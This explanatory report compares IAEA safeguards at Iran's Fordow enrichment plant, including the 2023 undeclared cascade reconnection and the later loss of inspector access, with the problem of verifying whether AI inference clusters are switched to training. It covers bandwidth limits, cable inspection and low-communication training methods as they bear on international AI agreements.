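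Iran says it made the switch on 16 January, in the hours after the inspectors' visit, although it may have prepared some of the work earlier. Goldston and colleagues assumed that changing the pipes at a large plant and letting the gas settle might take days. The modified sub-headers at Fordow may have made most of that work unnecessary, and so removed most of the warning time it normally gives inspectors.

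If Iran could switch back just as fast, even an unannounced inspection might sometimes have come too late to see the change. The two hours' notice that the IAEA may give is too short for days of pipework, but it may be long enough to change valve settings. The IAEA has not published how long the switch took.

### What do the five days show?

Five days was a short delay, since even 14 unannounced inspections a year leave an average gap of 26 days. The IAEA had told Iran in November that it would inspect Fordow more often, and the two inspections in January suggest that it did. But Iran no longer allowed the daily access on request that the JCPOA had provided for.

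The exact figure for the delay relies partly on Iran's account, because Iran supplied the date of the switch. The inspection on 16 January supports that date only if the inspectors checked the connection that day, and the IAEA does not state whether they did. If they did not, Iran could have made the change earlier.

A single case is also weak evidence of how fast inspectors would find the next one. The IAEA has not published how often it visited Fordow that winter. If visits came at random times and averaged five days apart, a change would have a 37 percent chance of going unseen for at least five days and a 14 percent chance of going unseen for at least ten.

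In March, Britain, France and Germany told the board they were especially concerned that Iran had made the change right after an inspection (UK Government, *Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2023). With an inspection every five days, a change made at an arbitrary time would have about a one-in-ten chance of falling within the half day after one. The timing is therefore suspicious, but one-in-ten coincidences are not rare. Operators might also prefer to wait until visitors have left before starting work.

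Iran could expect inspectors around 22 January, when the monthly verification took place, even if it knew nothing about their unannounced visits. The timing was therefore poor for hiding the change for long. Iran could have planned to switch back before the verification, but nothing the IAEA has published shows that it did.

Iran could not have made much material in those five days. At Fordow's average rate up to mid-February, the two cascades would have produced about 1.1 kilograms of UF6, containing 0.8 kilograms of uranium. That is about 2 percent of a significant quantity, the IAEA's measure for roughly one weapon, which would be about 42 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent enrichment.

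Iran's existing stockpile was the greater danger. By 12 February, Iran had about 87.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, in the form of UF6, which was more than two significant quantities. Albright and colleagues estimated that, with three cascades of advanced centrifuges, Iran would need 12 days to turn half of this stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. If inspectors took five days to discover this, governments would have seven days left to respond.

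Inspectors might have had an earlier warning, because Iran kept about 80 percent of the stock at Esfahan, under IAEA seals or cameras, and would have had to move some of that uranium to an enrichment plant first.

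## What can still be known once monitors are removed and inspectors kept out?

From outside a closed plant, the IAEA can see damaged buildings and passing vehicles. If its inspectors return, they can trace the pipes and see how the cascades are connected that day. Neither they nor any instruments they install then can record what the plant did while they were away. Iran has kept inspectors out of Natanz and Fordow since June 2025, but the monitoring record had gaps before that.

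### Why new equipment does not fill an old gap

Inspectors have continuity of knowledge only as long as the record has no gaps. Suppose they weigh a cylinder of UF6, measure its enrichment level and seal it. If the seal is intact a year later, they do not need to measure the cylinder again. If the seal is broken, they have to repeat the measurement, and if some of the uranium is gone, the new measurement will not show where it went.

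A whole plant's stock is harder to verify than a single cylinder because inspectors have to take the amount they last verified, add what the plant has made since, and subtract what has left. An enrichment monitor or camera installed after a gap in monitoring records only what happens after its installation. For the missing months, inspectors have to rely on the operator's records and look for contradictions in them.

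A new design information verification (DIV) can establish how the cascades are connected now, but the operator could have run them in a different arrangement for months and then changed them back. Swipe samples might reveal a higher enrichment level, but not how much enriched uranium the plant produced.

### What Iran stopped in 2021 and 2022, and what came back in 2023

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, so inspectors lost complementary access visits and early notice of new plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that inspectors have since had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges. Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants under the safeguards agreement, though no longer every day on request.

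At first the missing data looked recoverable, because under a temporary arrangement the IAEA's cameras kept running and Iran kept the recordings, which the agency hoped to collect later. In June 2022 Iran had all the JCPOA equipment removed. Grossi told reporters that this included 27 cameras, and the IAEA also removed the online enrichment monitor (OLEM) from the main Natanz plant. After that, there were no new recordings for the agency to recover.

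Some monitoring equipment returned in the spring of 2023, after the undeclared change at Fordow. The IAEA's report of 31 May 2023 lists cameras at workshops in Esfahan that make centrifuge parts, and enrichment monitors at Fordow and the pilot plant at Natanz, but lists no enrichment monitors at the main Natanz plant.

The new cameras could not show how many centrifuges Iran had built during the gap in monitoring. Davenport reported in March 2023 that the IAEA was concerned the gap would make it hard to reconstruct a record of Iran's activities and to verify some of the JCPOA's limits if the deal were restored. An IR-6 cascade at Fordow has 166 machines, so 1,000 uncounted centrifuges would be enough for six cascades. Inspectors at Natanz and Fordow would not see those centrifuges if Iran installed them somewhere else.

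### The declared change of December 2024

On 5 December 2024 Iran began feeding uranium enriched to 20 percent into two connected IR-6 cascades at Fordow, which had previously run on feed enriched to up to 5 percent. Iran had changed the connection between the same two cascades without notice in January 2023. This time it told the IAEA in advance, and the product was still to be enriched to 60 percent.

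The effect on output was large, because most of the separative work has already been done on richer feed. Albright and Burkhard (2024), in *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran*, calculate that producing a kilogram of 60 percent uranium takes slightly less than a quarter as much separative work from 20 percent feed as from 5 percent feed. Fordow's best recent average had been 5.7 kilograms a month, and multiplying that by a little more than four gives about 24 kilograms a month.

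The IAEA's figure was higher, at more than 34 kilograms a month, which is close to what an ideal cascade would make. Albright and Burkhard could not tell whether Iran or the agency had calculated it, or whether it was a forecast or an upper limit for planning inspections. Later IAEA estimates suggest that the figure was realistic. They show Iran's 60 percent stock growing from about 182 kilograms in late October 2024 to 440.9 kilograms in mid-June 2025, an average of about 34 kilograms a month. That increase includes production at the Natanz pilot plant, so it is only a rough check on Fordow.

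An enrichment monitor on the product pipe would have read 60 percent before and after the change, while one on the feed pipe would have shown a fourfold increase.

Iran's notice gave inspectors little time. On 2 December the IAEA asked Iran to wait until the agency had worked out and introduced the extra safeguards it needed. On 3 December inspectors found that Iran had begun preparing to install more pipework, and on 5 December the new feed was flowing. The agency warned that without more frequent and more intensive checks it could not promise to detect enrichment above 60 percent in time.

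Iran first accepted what the IAEA called "temporary additional safeguards activities". Later that month the agency reported that Iran had agreed to more frequent and intensive inspection at Fordow and was helping to implement it. The declaration therefore led to stronger inspection, as the hidden change of 2023 had done once inspectors found it. Neither set of new measures came before Iran changed how it ran the cascades.

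The December figures also show how quickly an unseen change could enlarge a gap in the record. Suppose inspectors had been absent for six months and knew only that the two cascades had been running. With the old feed, the pair would have made about 34 kilograms of 60 percent uranium. With the new feed, and enough of it, they could have made

34 × 6 = 204 kilograms

The difference of 170 kilograms is about four significant quantities, roughly enough for four weapons after further enrichment. An accurate count of the centrifuges when inspectors return would not narrow that range.

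### The bombing and the loss of access

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The agency's last estimate of the stock, for 13 June 2025, is 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including the 440.9 kilograms at up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the material at up to 60 percent. The figure for the other 8 kilograms is based on information from Iran and estimates from past operating records, so the starting point for a future count is not entirely measured.

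Inspectors should normally check such highly enriched material every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. By November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks in a row. When they return, they can weigh whatever Iran presents, but they will find it much harder to explain a shortfall. If Iran presented 400 kilograms and said the bombing had destroyed the rest, the missing 40.9 kilograms would be almost one significant quantity. Some of it might be under rubble, but inspectors would have to decide whether all of it was.

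Two attempts to restore access failed. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks. In November, Israel National News reported that inspectors had visited some of the 13 facilities the bombing had spared, but none of the seven damaged ones. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran.

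The second attempt came after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They went ahead only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Inspectors had already been there at the start of June, and they returned in September. Bushehr uses fuel-grade uranium from Russia and has no enrichment cascades.

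The JCPOA's limits no longer apply either. In September 2025 the Security Council reinstated six older resolutions that require Iran to suspend all enrichment, as the four Western governments recount in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran disputes the resolutions' legitimacy. They bar Iran from running any cascade, however it is connected, so a verifier would first have to establish whether any cascade is running, which the IAEA says it cannot do.

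On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. The referral is based on a June 2025 finding that Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that this finding predates the dispute over the bombed plants, and that Russia and China can veto any action by the council.

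In its next quarterly report, on 13 November 2026, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return. Without access, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News. This does not amount to accusing Iran of diverting any.

### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

Iran argues that it cannot open sites its enemies still threaten to bomb. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under attack. Its latest letter cites the American president's public threats against its nuclear facilities, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

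Iranian officials have named other conditions. On 15 November Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that the war must first end permanently and that the United States must meet Iran's terms. Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) reports that he called the request for access "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry". Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* reports that Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the IAEA could not demand inspections in the name of continuity of knowledge until it condemned the strikes.

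The United States, Britain, France and Germany argued at the 19 November board meeting that no technical obstacle prevented access and that the inspectors had long been ready. They accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In September they had acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but insisted that nobody can suspend the safeguards agreement, a legal view the IAEA shares.

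Iran's fear is reasonable. The United States, one of the four governments pressing for access, has bombed Iran's plants and would learn from an inspection report what survived. Still, the Cairo agreement was an attempt to meet those concerns, and Iran abandoned it before the second war. Iran has also not sent the written report on the damaged facilities and their uranium that Article 68 of the safeguards agreement requires "without delay". Sending that report would not endanger inspectors, although it too could help an attacker if it gave the uranium's location.

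Whichever side has the better argument, the delay means Grossi's inspectors will have to reconstruct a longer period, with more of the evidence buried or moved.

### What a satellite image can show

In the absence of inspectors, the IAEA studies commercial satellite images. They are good at showing damage above ground. In March 2026 the agency saw that the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant had been damaged, nine days before Iran first wrote to it about an attack on the site. Images taken after the 2025 strikes show damage at all three enrichment plants, according to Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

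Repeated images can also show activity or its absence. Early in 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, but could not determine the purpose without entering the sites. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had identified no work since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (La Nouvelle Tribune (2026)).

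That is useful evidence against a large reconstruction project at the known plants, but weaker evidence against work inside a surviving tunnel, where a few people could move equipment without changing anything on the surface. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* makes a similar point about the uranium. In November 2025 the IAEA still believed that the stock had not left the three sites, but Iran could have moved it within them.

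Overhead images cannot show how cascades connect at any resolution, because the pipes are indoors, and at Fordow they are under a mountain. The outside of the plant also gives few clues. The January 2023 change needed no new building, and the number of trucks carrying cylinders could have stayed the same, because the declared feed and product did. Similarly, an image of a data center's roof and cooling equipment would not show which chips the scheduler had grouped together.

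Other signs visible from above, such as ventilation, new power lines or snow melting on a roof, might suggest that a plant is running, but they would not show whether two cascades were working in parallel or in series.

Satellite monitoring also requires knowing where to look. Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the bombing in June 2025, and the agency cancelled its first inspection when the attacks began. Iran later wrote that the plant had been "subjected to" attack. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. It had not been able to examine the design either, so inspectors who gained access would have no verified layout to compare with the installed pipes.

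## How is an inference cluster switched to one large training job?

If a fast network already connects the servers of an inference cluster, the operator can switch them to a training job using only software, without anyone entering the room. The operator stops sending them user requests, assigns them to the job as one block, and loads the training program. If that network is missing, the operator has to install it first, which is more like fitting pipes at Fordow.

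### Chips, servers and networks

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors. Manufacturers mount several in each server and join them with short, very fast links. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia GPUs, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Each server held eight GPUs (*How DeepSeek Did It*), so the cluster had 256 servers.

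The fast links can also join a few neighboring servers. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that Amazon puts 16 of its Trainium2 chips in a server and connects four servers into a unit of 64 chips, using blue cables to distinguish these links from the rest of the network. The back-end network connects the groups through switches. A separate front-end network carries users' requests and the models' answers.

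The scheduler can change what a server does, but it cannot make a slow network fast.

### Why training needs more communication

The copies of a model in an inference cluster exchange little data with each other, because any copy can handle a user's request. The chips within a copy, however, may communicate constantly, because a large model does not fit on one chip. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) therefore describes both training and serving as highly synchronized. DeepSeek's serving system spread text generation over units of 18 servers, or 144 chips. An inference cluster can thus have good reasons to use a fast back-end network for serving alone.

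Training makes the copies of the model depend on each other. In the usual arrangement, each copy processes different examples and calculates gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The copies then combine their gradients and all make the same adjustment before the next step. Otherwise, they would become different models. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call high-bandwidth communication between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced systems.

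### The switch, step by step

The operator first drains the servers by sending new requests elsewhere and letting the servers finish the ones they already have. This is easiest at night, when the remaining servers can handle the demand. At a busy hour, users would notice slower service.

The scheduler then releases the servers and allocates them to the training job all at once. A job designed for 1,000 servers normally cannot begin with 900, because every step waits for all the servers. The scheduler also tries to choose servers close to each other on the network.

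Next, operators start the training program on every server. Each copy needs its own number and the addresses of the others, so that the copies can open connections and set the order in which they exchange data. One bad link can hold up the whole job, so operators often test the connections before starting it.

The chips also have to load the model and the first training data. Training takes more memory than inference because the chips store gradients and a running record for each parameter as well as the parameters. A common arrangement uses about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with two for inference at 16-bit precision. At those rates, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes (GB) for training instead of 140, or at least 14 chips with 80 GB of memory each instead of two. If the job has run before, the chips load a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and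 the running record, and continue from there.

How long the switch takes depends largely on how the operator has organized the cluster. Runway, which makes AI video generators, moves servers between separate production and research clusters. Dorsey and Kafonek (2026) report in *Borrowing the Night* that emptying a server, removing it from one cluster and setting it up in the other takes 20 to 60 minutes. If the two uses shared a cluster, they write, the transfer would require only a scheduling decision.

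Runway accepts the delay for reliability. A research job that goes wrong cannot bring down the service for customers, and engineers can test new drivers and network software on the research side first. Other operators mix the two uses. *Harvest* (2026) describes an Alibaba dataset covering 6,500 GPUs on 1,800 machines that ran both training and inference.

### How much data has to move?

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each gradient takes 16 bits, or two bytes. One full set of gradients then fills

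70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

Every participant has to end up with the sum of everyone's gradients. In a ring exchange, N participants form a circle, and each divides its gradients into N pieces. Each sends a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own version of that piece and sends the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, every participant holds one finished piece. Another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces to everyone else. Each participant therefore sends

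2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × 140 GB

The load on each participant is 245 GB with eight participants and almost 280 GB with a thousand. It never exceeds 280 GB, so adding participants hardly increases it.

Network speeds are in bits, and a byte is eight bits. A link of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries 50 GB a second, and a link of 1 Gb/s carries 0.125 GB. The exchange takes

280 ÷ 50 = 5.6 seconds at 400 Gb/s

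280 ÷ 0.125 = 2,240 seconds, or 37 minutes, at 1 Gb/s

In this example, each participant is one complete copy of the model with a single link that runs at full speed in both directions. In a real cluster, a copy occupies many chips, which often have a link each. Eight 400 Gb/s links would cut the exchange to 0.7 seconds. The chips can also send some gradients while still calculating others, or compress them into fewer bits. But real links lose time to delays and congestion, and splitting a model across chips creates traffic that the example leaves out. A 1 Gb/s link would still be too slow, because even if better software made the exchange ten times faster, it would take almost four minutes at every step.

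Serving text takes very little bandwidth compared with training. If a user receives 50 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word) and each token takes about four bytes, the answer needs 200 bytes a second. Ignoring overhead, a 1 Gb/s link could carry about 600,000 such answers at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a network limit based on this difference, which would give groups of chips enough outside bandwidth for inference tokens but too little for gradients.

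Training can manage with less bandwidth if the copies exchange updates less often. Each copy trains on its own for many steps, and then they combine the changes they have made. Assume that a step takes ten seconds of computing and that the chips wait during each exchange:

| Link | Exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | every step | 64% |
| 1 Gb/s | every step | 0.4% |
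| 1 Gb/s | every 500 steps | 69% |

In this example, a link 400 times slower does slightly better because the copies of the model use it 500 times less often. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the finished model may be worse, or the job may need more steps to reach the same quality. Each group of chips also has to be large enough to train a full copy by itself.

The scheduler would not need to put all the chips in one block, or even in one building. Scher and Thiergart expect such distributed training to cause serious trouble for verifiers, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could run a large job together.

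### Aryl, an early design for lending servers

*Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how to lend idle inference servers to training and take them back. The team came from ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and two Hong Kong universities. ByteDance kept separate clusters for inference and training. During one week in October 2020, about 65 percent of the GPUs in one inference cluster were busy on average, peaking near 95 percent. Meanwhile, jobs in the training cluster waited more than 50 minutes on average to start.

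In Aryl, the inference scheduler determines how many servers to lend for training and when to recall them. Each scheduler has a list of the servers it controls, and Aryl lends a server by adding it to the training scheduler's list, without physically moving the machine. Aryl lends only whole servers, so that training cannot slow down inference on the same machine. It lends them only within one data center, where the network is fast enough.

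Getting the servers back is harder, because training jobs are running on them. Jobs without checkpoints were common at ByteDance, and they lose all their progress when the scheduler interrupts them. Aryl first shrinks jobs that can continue on fewer chips. If that does not free enough servers, it looks for the ones whose return would interrupt the fewest jobs, so it prefers two servers that share one job to two that each run a separate job.

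Li and colleagues tested the design in a simulation, using a 15-day record of 50,390 training jobs. The average wait fell from 3,072 to 2,008 seconds, and the average time to finish a job, including the wait, fell from about 4.6 hours to 3.1. GPU use across both clusters rose from 52 to 66 percent. These figures include the benefit of letting some jobs grow and shrink. With lending alone, the average wait was 2,204 seconds, so lending accounted for most of the reduction in waiting time.

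The gains were smaller on a prototype with 64 GPUs, where waits were 1.38 times shorter and jobs finished 1.22 times sooner. Taking servers back interrupted about 9 percent of the jobs and added an average overhead of 63 seconds each time. The paper calls Aryl ready for deployment but does not report that ByteDance deployed it.

Aryl shared the borrowed servers among many jobs, which is easier than assembling a block of servers for one large job. Hardware also limited which training jobs could use the borrowed servers. ByteDance's inference cluster mainly used weaker GPUs with half the memory of those in its training cluster, and at most 21 percent of the training jobs could run on any GPU type.

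That obstacle has shrunk for some operators. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. But the trend could reverse, because Rack2Cloud's *The Training/Inference Split Is Now Hardware* describes racks announced in 2026 that are built only for inference.

### What operators reported in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, DeepSeek described using all its servers to serve users during the busy daytime hours and moving some of them to research and training each night. Its overview of the system, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, gives an average of about 227 servers serving users. With eight GPUs each, they had some 1,800 GPUs, nearly as many as DeepSeek had used to train V3. The overview does not give the number of servers moved at night or the time the move took.

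Anthropic seems to do something similar on a much larger scale at Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centers. James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, says on AWS's customer page that almost a million Trainium2 chips there are "training and serving Claude". Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that most of the chips serve users, but some work on training runs in the evening. The runs pause during the day, when demand returns. Albergotti does not name a source for this detail.

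Runway has published the fullest account. Its demand peaks at about 9 a.m. New York time and can fall by more than half by the evening. A program divides the week into five types of period, such as weekday nights, and applies a prepared schedule to each. Because transfers are slow, it moves servers before demand changes. Dorsey and Kafonek recall that one night production freed an entire large block of GPUs, all of which went to research.

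Runway's largest training jobs do not depend on this arrangement. The borrowed servers run jobs that the scheduler may interrupt and queue again, while each research team's guaranteed share stays on servers that are never reassigned. An operator that wanted to train one large model on borrowed servers would have to pause training every morning, as Anthropic reportedly does, or keep users waiting.

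Operators also move chips from training to inference. When OpenAI's image generator went viral in March 2025, the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve users, its president, Greg Brockman, says in a video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a similar account that May, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. Neither said how many chips the company moved or how long the move took.

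A whole site can also change its use. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 GPUs. It expected to have the capacity within the month and use it to serve Claude subscribers. Elon Musk said he was willing to lease the site because his AI company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

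Another reason, according to Tom's Hardware, is that Colossus 1's mix of chip generations made it unsuitable for training Musk's model, Grok. The mix could plausibly make training inefficient, because a synchronized job runs at the pace of its slowest chips, while separate inference copies can each run at their own pace. But Musk's statement implies that his company had trained models at Colossus 1 before the move, so the mix cannot have made training impossible. A verifier should not assume that a cluster now serving users lacks the network needed to train a model.

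### Reinforcement learning is both

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model might write a hundred answers to a math problem, and a program scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model tries the next problems.

Writing the answers is inference, and the chips do the same arithmetic whether an answer goes to a customer or to the scoring program. Operators can run this work on one group of chips and the parameter updates on another, and the first group may be much larger.

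The network traffic of the chips that write answers also resembles inference, because they send out text and do not have to exchange gradients. They need the new parameters from time to time, which take up 140 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. Receiving them takes about 19 minutes at 1 Gb/s, but the chips can keep writing with the old version meanwhile.

Suppose that 800 of a training job's 1,000 chips generate answers and the other 200 update the model. If an agreement counted only the 200 as training chips, the operator could do most of the training work on chips declared for inference. If it counted all 1,000, a verifier would need to know where the answers went. Even knowing this might not be enough, because an operator can save the answers it gives to ordinary users and train on them months later.

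Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. They acknowledge that future agreements may also have to cover inference or post-training, the later phase that includes reinforcement learning.

### How does this compare with re-piping a cascade?

Operators need pipes, fittings and people in the hall to reconnect cascades, or at least valves and headers prepared in advance. They can switch a cluster by changing the scheduler's settings, if they have permission. A cluster without a back-end network is the closest equivalent to cascades without a crossover pipe. Its operator would have to install switches and many cables, which an inspector could find before any training began.

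Goldston and colleagues estimate that re-piping a large plant might take days, but Iran's account of January 2023 suggests that a prepared plant can be re-piped within a day. Runway needs up to an hour for each transfer. A shared cluster could release its servers even faster, although a very large job would take longer to assemble and test.

Cascade reconfiguration and a cluster's switch to training differ most in how often they happen. Iran is known to have changed the connection between Fordow's two IR-6 cascades three times in about two years, counting the original connection in November 2022. Runway moves servers every day to save money. Requiring AI companies to announce each change in advance, as Iran's safeguards agreement does for Iran, would produce frequent notices about routine business. An agreement on AI would probably need a different rule, such as a limit on how many chips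 one job may use or for how long.

Reconfiguring a cascade can add pipes, which stay until someone removes them, and leaking gas leaves particles that inspectors can collect later. After a training job, the racks and cables look as they did before. The remaining evidence is mostly data: checkpoints, the scheduler's logs and, at Runway, schedule files in a system that records each edit. An inspector could learn a great deal from these records, but the operator holds them and may be able to delete or alter them. The chips' power use and network traffic change during the job, but someone has to measure them at the time.

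Visits alone would therefore achieve little. If inspectors came at random once a day on average, the chance that none arrived during an eight-hour night job would be

e^(−8/24) = 0.72, or 72 percent

An inspector who did arrive in time would see the same machines as during the day. The operator could also save a checkpoint in the morning and continue the next night, so a job needing 30 full days of computing would finish after 90 nights.

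## Can limits and monitors on the network reveal the switch?

An agreement could make the switch impractical by allowing fast links only within small groups of chips, and inspectors could check the cabling much as they check pipes at an enrichment plant. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, five of which limit bandwidth or latency. If a cluster keeps its fast back-end network, the verifier has to monitor traffic inside the building, and researchers have so far only proposed devices for that.

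### Fast links inside, slow links outside

Scher and Thiergart would divide a cluster into pods of 128 chips, with links of at least 400 Gb/s inside each pod and only 1 Mb/s between pods. They want a large training job to take about 100 times longer than it would on the same chips with fast links throughout.

They base the limit on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, one set of its gradients fills 810 GB, and a training step took about 6.2 seconds. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send and receive

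810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds = 131 GB a second

Serving text needs about 1.5 million times less bandwidth. A pod that processes users' prompts at 40,000 tokens a second, with 17 bits per token, needs 0.68 Mb/s.

The limit has to be far below 131 GB a second because training can use a network more sparingly. Scher and Thiergart assume that each pod trains alone for 100 steps, or about ten minutes, and that compression makes each update 100 times smaller, or 8.1 GB. A 1 Mb/s link carries 0.000125 GB a second, so sending one update takes

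8.1 ÷ 0.000125 = 64,800 seconds, or 18 hours

The pods would spend 18 hours communicating for every ten minutes of computing, which would slow the job by a factor of about 105. A single pod working alone would take 128 times as long as all 128 pods on a fast network, so connecting the other 127 at 1 Mb/s would hardly help.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways hardware could enforce such a limit. The first is a fixed set, in which each chip connects at high speed only to the other chips in its pod and stops working if it detects an unauthorized change. The second is an adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and a regulator can raise or lower how many chips each one may connect to.

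A cap is easier to change than cabling, but an inspector cannot see it and has to trust the chips. Fixed sets make repairs difficult, and O'Gara and colleagues list securely replacing broken chips as an open question. Both systems are still proposals, and either could fail if an operator compromised a few devices and used them to pass data between groups.

### Checking the cables

Physical limits are simpler to inspect. An inspector could choose pods at random, follow every cable that leaves them and compare the result with the declared layout. Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and would check the supply of network equipment to confirm that cables sold as slow are slow. The inspector would not need to see the model, its training data or the code, which makes access easier to negotiate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also lists tamper-resistant enclosures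 and logs of which chips communicated.

Cameras matter more here than in a cascade hall, because a technician can plug in a cable in minutes and remove it before inspectors' next visit. Electronic seals on unused switch ports and cabinet doors could report the work as it happened. Neither cameras nor seals would reveal a radio link. Scher and Thiergart warn that a 500 Mb/s connection, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, might be enough to bring a pod into a training job, and suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage to block radio signals.

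Routine repairs would cause many alarms. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's training records to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 hardware failures a day. If technicians had to break a seal for a quarter of the repairs, inspectors would have 24 broken seals to explain every day. Camera footage of each repair would help, but someone would have to review it.

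### What the limits cost inference

A 128-chip pod can serve Llama 3.1 405B comfortably, but DeepSeek spreads text generation over units of 144 chips, so its system would not fit without changes. Larger pods would fit DeepSeek's system but would give the operator more chips to train on within each pod.

Loading a model is harder, because an 810 GB model takes 75 days to transfer at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose network equipment with a physical switch that occasionally allows high speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model would load in 16 seconds.

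Pods could use the same 16 seconds to exchange a full training update. By then they would have trained separately for about 28,000 steps, which is probably too many for the copies to combine well. A longer or more frequent window would make the exchange more useful. Opening the window only for incoming data would let operators load models without letting updates out. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data in normal operation but leave the details of the window to future work.

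Images, audio and video also need much more bandwidth than text. Some pods could serve only text, while others handle larger files under closer supervision. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to solve this problem. Most of the burden would fall on companies that sell video generation.

### Training methods that communicate little

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that newer training methods undermine the case for limiting interconnection. In DiLoCo, the best known of them, the copies of a model combine their updates only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart cite a test on a model with 150 million parameters, in which combining updates every 500 steps worked about as well as standard training. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than standard training when updates were combined every 125 steps, and worse still when they were combined every 500.

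*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes groups of chips that send pieces of their models to a central program while they continue training. The program combines whatever has arrived without waiting for every group. The resulting models performed about as well as models trained the standard way. A slow or disconnected group no longer stops the job, so a verifier cannot count on one bad link to halt training.

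*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained together over the internet. Each participant sent only the largest changes within each small block of parameters, rounded to a few bits, and later updates corrected for what this left out. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that, with the same method on an 8-billion-parameter model, an exchange took 12 seconds on average over a connection that never exceeded 500 Mb/s.

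At 1 Mb/s that exchange could take up to 500 times as long, or 100 minutes. For a model with nine times as many parameters, it could take 15 hours if the data grew in proportion. These results therefore show that a limit of a few hundred Mb/s wouldn't prevent training, but not that anyone can train a large model efficiently at 1 Mb/s.

To avoid the slowdown in Scher and Thiergart's example, pods would have to train for 18 hours, or about 10,500 steps, between exchanges. That is about 20 times as many steps as in the DiLoCo tests they cite. Cutting the data exchanged by a further factor of 100 would also remove the slowdown. Scher and Thiergart doubt that new methods will reduce the bandwidth training needs to what text needs, but they expect that regulators may have to lower the limit over time. Regulators have some room to do so, because tokens could probably be compressed from 17 bits each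 to less than one.

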